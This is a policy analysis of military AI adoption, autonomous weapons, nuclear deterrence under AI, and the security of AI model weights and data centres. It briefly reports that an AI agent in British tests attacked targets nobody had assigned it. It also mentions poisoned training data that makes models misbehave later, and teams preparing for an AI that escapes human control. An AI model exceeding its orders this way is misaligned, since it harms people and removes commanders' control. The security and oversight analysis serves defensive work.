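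A model that plans repairs needs maintenance records, which may be spread across dozens of incompatible systems whose owners have little reason to share them. Armed forces can easily buy the model and find a year later that nobody can connect it to those systems.

**Training and doctrine.** Troops need to practise with AI before a war, and doctrine (the agreed way a force fights) must also change. If officers take 6 hours to write a strike plan and 30 hours to approve it, an AI that writes the plan instantly cuts the total time by only a sixth. Most of the time saved would come from changing the approval process, which requires senior officers to give up some control.

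In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels looks for all these kinds of change in the American and Chinese armed forces. He thinks AI is more likely in the near term to complete the existing revolution in sensors and precision weapons than to start a new one.

Horowitz's argument assumes that rivals can get the technology, as they now can by waiting a few months for open-weight models, so it would be weaker if the inventor kept AGI to itself. An AGI could also do some of the work of adoption, such as writing software to connect old databases or drafting new doctrine, though troops would still need time to learn the doctrine.

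### The warning from Los Alamos

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) claims that the existing US defence programme "cannot by itself" preserve national security against AI-enabled threats. Its three authors work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Defence planning depends on weapons development keeping pace with science, and they think AI will prevent it from doing so. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, for example, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

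An analyst extrapolating from past trends in about 2010 or 2015 would have forecast some recent AI advances much later than they came. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain of about 15.5 doublings that would take 23 years if computing speed doubled every 18 months. Predictions of protein structure reached an accuracy that the earlier rate of progress would not have delivered until the 2070s. AI also proposed nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the old rate of 2,500 a year.

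These examples show that AI can upset forecasts in some fields, but they are selected successes. Materials scientists have questioned how many of the compounds are new or useful. Even with faster simulations, a military still has to build its missiles. The paper itself identifies no AI breakthrough that could yet undermine American military superiority.

The paper's economic argument is more convincing. Six experts paid $20,000 a month each would cost $1.44 million a year and might produce one promising idea for breaking a code. The paper estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, an AI idea could be nearly five million times less likely to work and still offer the same value for money. This holds only when checking an answer costs little, as it does for a code but not for a new submarine. The paper gives no evidence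 that current agents' ideas would work even that often.

Generous and colleagues want to keep the existing programme but add to it:

- An "AI Factory for Defense Science" would give the national laboratories enough computing power to search for threats and defences on a large scale.
- Closer partnerships with AI companies would let defence scientists use frontier models in secret work.
- A broader range of ways to retaliate would make it harder for one discovery to defeat the American deterrent, though the authors admit this could start an arms race.
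- Dedicated teams would prepare for an AI that escapes human control.
- A new organisation inside the laboratories would test different ways of working, protected from the old procedures.

The laboratories would receive much of the money for this programme, so Congress should ask someone independent of them to check the case for it. The AI factory could start with a limited trial in which its agents work on a problem that experts have already solved in secret. If the agents found nothing useful, there would be less reason to pay to expand it.

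### What armed forces are doing

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

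Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which had six months to demonstrate something to a user. Among them, Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting, Agent Network develops AI agents for planning and running battles, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million staff.

Many of the other orders fit Horowitz's argument closely. Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a companion memorandum that reorganises the department's data system around a "War Data Platform". Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose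 funding. New systems must have modular designs, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help.

Hegseth's approach is weakest on testing. He lists "test and evaluation" among the possible "blockers" to remove, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks in a race, but he gives no evidence that they are greater, and what holds for an office assistant may not hold for a weapon. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the annual defence act also sets binding requirements, which programme managers have to meet while hurrying.

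On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the cheaper, more numerous weapons that RAND favours, saying that the United States needs "both quality and quantity". The command is still a proposal. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that a small Pentagon office has until 1 October 2027 to prepare for it, while the army, navy and air force keep most of the money and do most of the buying. The command may also need new powers from Congress.

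The project's leaders want to decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on combat performance and exercises, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also want commanders in Europe and the Pacific to choose different mixes, which makes sense given the distances. Their October letter set no date for operational tests to begin. A further memo, which came two months after Hegseth's announcement, sets near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

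China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and its armed forces call their own programme "intelligentization". RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals, so Beijing seems to agree with Horowitz that a good model is not enough. In 2024 China created an Information Support Force to run military networks.

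Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 suggested an army mix of 20% crewed vehicles and aircraft, 40% reusable systems such as drones, and 40% expendable ones such as shells and one-way drones. It also called for a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors and weapons by 2027. The government had already commissioned a study of AI's strategic risks, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024).

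NATO members agreed in 2025 to aim to adopt new technologies within 24 months at most. This is much longer than the Pentagon's 30 days, but it covers equipment as well as software. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include reliability and the ability to switch a system off. A joint force would have to work out what happens when an American unit updates its AI every month and an ally's safety certificate covers only the old version.

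### How adoption goes wrong

An AI system that works on a test range may fail in fog, under jamming, or against an enemy who has learned to fool it. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and for a failure rate below 0.1% they need about 3,000. An updated model may need all of these trials again, which is hard to do with real aircraft if updates come every 30 days.

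Simulation can supply most of those trials, but *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2020) warns of a trade-off between a simulation's speed and how well its results carry over to the real world. Testers should repeat a random sample of the simulated trials outdoors. If the system fails much more often there, they cannot rely on the other simulated results. They should also check whether an agent stays within its orders, since in British tests GPT-6 Astra attacked targets nobody had given it.

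Military crews can trust automated systems too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board found that the system ran largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software.

Suppose an AI gives the wrong advice 5% of the time, while an operator working alone is wrong 3% of the time. If the operator catches 80% of the AI's mistakes, the error rate falls to 1%, but if the operator catches only 20%, it rises to 4%, which is worse than having no AI. Testers can measure this by planting false recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. The planted errors have to be rare, or operators will become more suspicious than they would be in a war. The Pentagon plans to judge its AI partly by how much people use it, a measure that would count a unit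 that accepts every recommendation as a success.

Officers who rely on AI may lose the ability to plan without it. Satellite navigation created a similar risk, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt the satellite system. A force can test for lost planning skills by switching off a unit's AI without warning during an exercise and comparing its performance with that of units whose officers learned to plan without AI. It needs to record that baseline now, while there are still such officers.

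**Dependence on a few suppliers.** Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to use commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified American networks. Headquarters that share a model would share its mistakes, and the supplier could raise its prices or withdraw. Testers can assess this dependence by ordering a unit to replace its main model within, say, a week and measuring how much its work suffers. If the unit needs the original supplier's help to make the switch, its system is not modular in practice, even if it was designed to be.

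### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. The strongest military argument for such weapons is that they keep working when the enemy jams communications. Some decisions also have to be made faster than people can make them, which is why warships already have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Supporters add that a machine feels no fear or anger, and that a well-tested one might kill fewer civilians than a tired soldier. A country that gave up autonomous weapons would also have to trust its enemies to do the same.

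Opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can reliably recognise a civilian, or a soldier who is trying to surrender. Many also think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. When a machine does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, it may be impossible to say who was responsible. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some military uses of AI could speed up conflicts or loosen human control over them. Generous and colleagues suggest that governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own people would die.

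Better tests could settle some questions in this dispute, such as whether a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions. But they would not persuade someone who opposes letting machines kill people under any circumstances, and they cannot show how a weapon would behave against a new kind of deception.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. American policy since 2012 has instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it permits autonomous weapons that pass a review. Hegseth has ordered officials to align the department's existing AI policies with his January memo, which could affect how they apply the human judgment requirement.

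A government could allow autonomous defence against missiles and drones while requiring a person to approve attacks on people. Jamming would make this rule harder to keep, because an army that cannot communicate with its drones would have to let them choose human targets or stop using them to attack people.

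## Preserving nuclear deterrence and crisis communication

Human approval matters most for nuclear weapons, but it gives little protection if the person approving has to decide in a panic. Leaders can take their time only if their second-strike capability would survive a surprise attack. If they believe it would, they can wait for better information when an alarm sounds, because the country could still retaliate an hour later. An enemy who believes it would survive also has little to gain by striking first.

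States protect their nuclear weapons by hiding them, hardening them or keeping them ready to move. The United States has submarines, underground silos and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on four submarines and keeps at least one at sea. Advanced AI could help an attacker find these weapons, block the order to fire, or shoot down missiles that survived a first strike. It could also leave leaders less time to decide how to respond.

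### Finding submarines and launchers

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI would let an attacker search far more sensor data.

Submarines are still very hard to find in the ocean. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Suppose a submarine's missiles have enough range for it to patrol 30 million square kilometres, roughly a third of the Atlantic. If an underwater microphone can hear a quiet submarine 5 km away, it covers about 79 square kilometres, and an attacker would need about 380,000 microphones to cover the patrol area. Each would need power and a way to send data, which is slow underwater. AI that could pick out fainter sounds and double the range to 10 km would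 reduce the number to about 95,000, but it couldn't detect sounds that never reach a microphone.

Instead of searching the whole ocean, an attacker could station underwater drones outside the few known ports that submarines leave from and have the drones follow them. The drones would have to keep up with a nuclear-powered vessel for weeks while the defender tried to catch or divert them. American seabed microphones already tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War, until Moscow built quieter ones.

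Mobile launchers are easier to spot than submarines, but an attacker also has to keep them in sight. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile force, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors are much better now, and AI can search their images within minutes. But a launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km during a missile's half-hour flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep watching every launcher at once and redirect the weapons in flight. North Korea has more reason than Russia to worry about an attacker managing this, because it is small and has few good roads.

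### The odds for twelve submarines

The US Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines. If an attacker finds and destroys each submarine at sea with independent probability p, the chance that at least one of n survives is 1 − pⁿ.

| Chance of losing each submarine | 12 at sea | 8 at sea | 1 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% | 57% | 10% |
| 99% | 11% | 8% | 1% |

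A fleet of 12 is therefore fairly safe at 90% but seriously vulnerable at 99%. Some of its submarines are always in port, where they are easy to find, so the column for 8 is more realistic.

An attacker must also sink the submarines it finds. If it has a 99% chance of finding each of 12 submarines, the chance that at least one survives is 11% if it sinks every submarine it finds, and about 75% if it sinks only 90% of them.

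Assuming that the searches are independent can greatly overstate the chance that at least one submarine stays hidden. Suppose a new sensor has a 90% chance of exposing the whole fleet of 12 and a 10% chance of exposing none of it. The attacker still has a 90% chance of finding each submarine, but the chance that at least one stays hidden is only 10%, compared with 72% if the searches were independent.

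Neither side can measure these probabilities well. An attacker would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%, and 29 to be equally confident that it is above 90%. A navy may get a few dozen chances in several years, and the rival can change its tactics in the meantime. The attacker also can't rehearse sinking all the submarines at once. The defender may be unable to tell a submarine that an enemy is quietly following from one that nobody has found.

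Even at 99%, the attacker would face an 11% chance of retaliation from at least one submarine carrying 16 missiles. That should deter almost any leader in peacetime, but it might not deter one convinced that nuclear war was about to start anyway.

### Blocking the order to fire

Submarines that survive an attack are of little use if nobody can order them to retaliate. A cyberattack might disable warning systems, corrupt the information leaders receive, or cut their communications with the forces.

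Nuclear command systems are difficult targets because states isolate them and build several ways to send the same order. American submarines, for instance, can receive messages by very low frequency radio, including from aircraft. If an attacker had a 90% chance of blocking each of three independent channels, at least one would still work 27% of the time. The attacker could not rehearse against the real system, and a routine change might remove the flaw the attack relied on. AI's best hacking results so far come from test networks that nobody was monitoring, whereas states monitor their nuclear command systems closely. Britain also has a backup that hackers cannot reach, because each of its missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed.

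The danger grows as states replace old equipment with connected software, especially if separate channels begin to share a supplier or component. Spying can also accidentally cause a crisis. Some satellites give warning of both conventional and nuclear attacks, so an intruder trying to disrupt a conventional war could seem to be preparing for a nuclear one.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

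Missile defences threaten deterrence mainly when a country uses them after striking first, because they then face only the few missiles that survived the strike. If one submarine survives and fires 16 missiles with four warheads each, a defence that stops 90% of the 64 warheads lets through about six. One that stops 99% still has a 47% chance of missing at least one.

Existing defences fall far short of that standard. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, and these interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of tests. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but this is hard in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. The attacker can also add decoys and warheads, probably more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors.

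A defence can affect a rival's plans before it works. In 2018, Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as an answer to American missile defence. Golden Dome, the much larger system that President Trump announced in 2025, could encourage Russia and China to build more nuclear weapons.

### Less time to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take half as long. AI that checked warning data in seconds could give a leader more of that time to think. But if each side expects the other to use faster machines, both may automate more steps. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre asks how anyone could control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed, and says there are no good answers yet.

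The best-known example of a person correcting a machine is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm because he thought a real American attack would be much larger. Nobody can know whether an AI would have done the same, given that Soviet doctrine favoured quick retaliation. Engineers could program Petrov's reasoning into a system today, but the next false alarm may require reasoning that nobody has thought to program.

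An alarm alone is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 0.1%. AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would raise that chance to only about 1%. But if leaders in a crisis thought the chance of an attack that day was one in a thousand, they would put the chance that the original system's alarm was real at about 50%.

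### Why fear is dangerous before anything is lost

Fear can therefore make the same false alarm far more dangerous. Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO ran Able Archer, an exercise that simulated the use of nuclear weapons. According to an article in ThePrint, Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared their own forces. NATO had frightened them without any new weapon, though historians disagree about how close they came to acting.

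A government that expects AI to expose its submarines in five years may build more warheads or plan to fire as soon as it receives warning of an attack. It could also let junior commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. All these steps make an accidental war more likely, even if the submarines turn out to be safe. The government's rivals will see these steps and may not believe the preparations are defensive.

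Governments can add to this fear by boasting. A navy that advertises its AI for tracking submarines may win a bigger budget, but it may also lead its rival to put missiles on higher alert. Keeping quiet only partly solves the problem, because the rival may imagine a more capable system than the one that exists.

### Choosing countermeasures

| Countermeasure | Helps most against | Main drawback |
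|---|---|---|
| More varied forces | A breakthrough against one type of weapon | Very high cost and decades of work |
| Decoys | Better sensors | Rivals may mistake them for real weapons and build more |
| Hardened communications | Cyberattack and strikes on headquarters | Shared flaws can go unnoticed until a crisis |
| Human control of launch | False alarms and faulty software | Takes time and requires a leader who is alive |

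Having several types of nuclear forces can help even when each type is vulnerable. If the chance that some survive is 11% for submarines, 30% for mobile launchers and 20% for bombers, the chance that at least one type survives is about 50%. This assumes the three risks are independent, but an AI good at combining data from many sensors might expose two types at once. Decoys are cheaper and quicker to build. They suit mobile launchers better than submarines, since a convincing underwater decoy has to move and sound like a submarine for weeks.

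Hardened communications should probably come first. They cost less than a new class of submarine, help in ordinary breakdowns, and make human control easier to keep. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. By most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker, but it shows how fear of losing command can push a state towards automation. Leaders who trust that they or a successor can still order retaliation have less reason to delegate that decision to a machine.

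### Human control since 2024

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brookings traces the statement to five years of unofficial talks that it held with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The statement was short, had no means of verification and did not include Russia. It also left open how far AI could analyse warnings, recommend targets or advise the person who decides. Leaving this open may have made it easier to agree, because neither side had to reveal how its command system works.

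Two years later, American officials described a broader understanding. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any" military decision, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would seem to rule out the automatic guns that already defend warships against missiles, while the second could allow a great deal, depending on what counts as major.

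The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but did not mention a rule for military decisions. Planners should therefore treat the Shenzhen understanding as an American description of a conversation until the two governments publish a shared text.

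### A false report about a Chinese ship

A person can approve every step and still act on something an AI got wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

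Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises what CNN's sources said. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion, and the analyst used AI again to turn it into a standard report. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely, found that AI had helped produce the report, and stopped the operation.

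Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), in The Intercept, relays CNN's account and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. The evidence supports much less. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one unnamed source. Nobody has said that AI controlled a weapon or that either country prepared to use nuclear weapons, and boarding a ship does not always lead to war. CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Defense Department neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) called the incident "as-yet independently unverified".

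If CNN's sources are right, people were in charge throughout, and the mistake still got as far as a boarding party. The standard format probably made it worse by hiding where the conclusion came from. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking information from AI. A sensible rule would label any finding that depends on AI and require an analyst to check it against the original evidence before anyone uses force. That takes time, but the ship was presumably days from port, so an analyst could have done the check.

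### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A week after CNN's story, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would be held in November.

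The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "SI", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The leaders also seemed to want different things. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

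InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement of the channel gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would qualify or what each side would share. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest how to fill some of these gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

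A low threshold for calling would produce many calls about minor break-ins, which officials might stop taking seriously, while a high one could mean that nobody calls until it is too late. Each side also has reasons to stay silent, since reporting an accident can reveal what its models can do. A country could agree to report that something has gone wrong and which systems are at risk without explaining how the model works.

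On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe talks between the leaders but do not mention a formal session of the dialogue. Trump said afterwards that the two countries would work on "joint guardrails", but gave no details. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

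The case of the Chinese ship shows another gap. Sisson divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI, but here an analyst made an ordinary mistake with a chatbot. The American officers may not have known that AI was involved until shortly before the operation. In a crisis like that, the two countries would probably have to rely on their existing military hotlines, and one side might not answer. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

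## Guarding AI models, chips and data centres

Hotlines would come under even more strain if one country caught the other stealing its best AI model or sabotaging the data centre training it. Most of what a thief or saboteur would target belongs to a handful of private companies, which largely decide for themselves how well to guard it.

### What there is to steal or sabotage

Model weights are the most obvious target. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copied the weights could avoid that expense and run the model without safeguards for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

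A thief could also steal the methods that companies use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress has almost the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are so small. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and its owner limits outgoing data to 200 kilobytes a second, roughly the text that 1,000 simultaneous users would receive. Copying out the weights would take about four months, but sending out a page describing a new method would take a fraction of a second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are useful. The limits suit an internal research system much better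 than a public service, because with a million simultaneous users the limit would have to be 1,000 times higher, and copying out the weights could take under three hours.

Tampering may do more damage than theft, because the owner goes on trusting the model. An attacker might plant training data that makes a model fail or misbehave later. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want companies to hold all outside data in an isolated area until software and a person have checked it. They admit that the best available checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

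Insiders could help with any of these attacks. If each person with access to the weights has a one in 2,000 chance per year of stealing them, perhaps under blackmail, the yearly chance of a theft is about 39% with 1,000 such people and 1.5% with 30. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. An employee can also reveal a method without meaning any harm, for example in a conversation at a conference.

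### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced the scale of security levels (SLs) that most people now use to discuss how well model weights are protected. Its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts which ones each of five increasingly capable kinds of attacker could carry out. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop one kind of attacker and all weaker ones.

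| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of sensitive uses |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
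| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

If each layer of security had a 50% chance of stopping an attacker, an attacker would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. These figures only hold if the layers are independent. For example, an administrator who can switch off five of the eight layers could leave only three in place.

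The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against any attacker to the belief that nothing is enough against a top state. A company's claim to have reached SL4 would therefore be much harder to interpret than a claim to SL2. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up five matching levels for methods. These rely mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important method. A company that thought thieves were more interested in its weights could choose a high level for the weights and a lower one for its methods.

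### Where developers stand, and what SL5 would cost

There is little public evidence about the security levels companies have reached. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and corporate spies but not the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders, a target of roughly SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum summary, puts most companies at SL2 or SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk, a specialist said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. None of these sources is an audit, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their weaknesses.

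Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier AI companies, designed the SL5 standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own research. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on that forecast SL5 would arrive a year or two after the system that most needed it.

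The SL5 standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and up to $1 billion. Resisting such an attacker would require shielded buildings like those intelligence agencies use, and chips with security features that take years to develop. Staff would need vetting close to a government security clearance, which a company may lack the legal powers to do alone. As a hypothetical example, if SL5 added 5% to the cost of a $40 billion data centre, that site would cost an extra $2 billion.

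Slower research may be the larger drawback. The standard would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, and every program that accesses them would have to be tested and digitally signed. Each enclosure holding weights would have to fit in one building, and staff would move large amounts of data between enclosures by carrying encrypted drives. Today's methods for training one model across several sites might not work at all under this rule. Protecting methods to the same standard would intrude further into researchers' daily lives, limiting their travel and whom they may talk to.

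A rough calculation shows when security is worth the delay it causes. Suppose it slows research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over a rival. The security is worth the delay if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.2/6, or 20 percentage points. With a three-month lead, it would have to cut the chance by more than 40 points, so a company that cares only about its lead might refuse. But the calculation leaves out the harm that criminals or a hostile state could do with the stolen model. The public would bear most of that harm, which is a good argument for the government to pay part of the cost of security. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5.

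### What specialists would do first

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists what would do most to improve AI security. After a round of interviews, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the options at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. The organisers then ranked the options by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which also accounted for how much work others were already doing.

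| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | A shared library of security tools and advice |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for the toughest security tests |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may do and access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Chips that protect weights while in use | A way of managing the risks of AI agents |

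Only information sharing and the management of AI agents made the top ten on both lists, so they look like the safest places to start. Government background checks for staff with sensitive access came tenth for cost-effectiveness.

The rankings reflect the judgement of 14 people, and a different group might have ordered the options differently. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies and would gain from the option ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND told its outside reviewers to look for signs of bias.

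### Threatening to punish theft

Under the option ranked most important, the United States would decide in advance how to respond if a foreign state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. A detailed, mostly secret policy would guide officials, and a short public statement would warn rivals to expect consequences such as sanctions. Gekker and colleagues argue that without such a statement, a rival may assume that stealing from a private company carries little risk.

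The threat of punishment should deter a state from stealing an AI model if the cost of the punishment, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the value of the theft. If stealing a model saves a state $1 billion and punishment is 50% likely, the punishment has to cost it more than $2 billion. Sanctions could cost that much, but they would have far less effect on a government that thought the model would decide the balance of power.

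Investigators can often work out privately who was responsible, but proving it in public without exposing their sources is harder. A threat must also be specific enough to be believed, but a very precise one could force a president into a response he does not want. Gekker and colleagues add that naming certain data centres as strategic assets reveals to rivals which ones matter most. Washington also cannot easily call sabotage unacceptable while threatening to sabotage others under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

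Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts and to make them a condition of the relevant contracts (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

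Section 6601 addresses the danger more directly, but it is only guidance, so no one has to follow it. Section 1513 has more force because a company that ignores the standards could lose sales. But it is meant to protect the Pentagon, so it may do little to protect a powerful model that a company has built but not yet sold, which could be the one a rival most wants.

### Why data centres make tempting targets

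A rival that can't steal a model may still be able to stop its owner from training or running it. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly what 790,000 American homes use on average. A single attack on a site that size could halt a project that took years to build. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

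Clancy and Naugle's model of competition between states, a causal diagram without numbers, includes electricity, water, data and skilled staff as targets alongside chips. An attacker can stop a country from using its chips by disrupting the supply of power or cooling water. A data centre's weakest point is often the transformers outside the building that supply its electricity, which can take years to replace.

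Hardening a data centre means adding walls, barriers against drones, guards and separate power lines. It works well against intruders and small drones, and protecting a transformer costs little compared with the chips that depend on it. But cooling equipment needs open air, and no practical wall will stop a large missile.

**Spare capacity** shortens the interruption an attack causes. A company can keep a spare transformer and install its own generators. It can also regularly save a copy of an unfinished training run at another site, which needs to be guarded as carefully as the original, so that an attack destroys hours of work instead of months.

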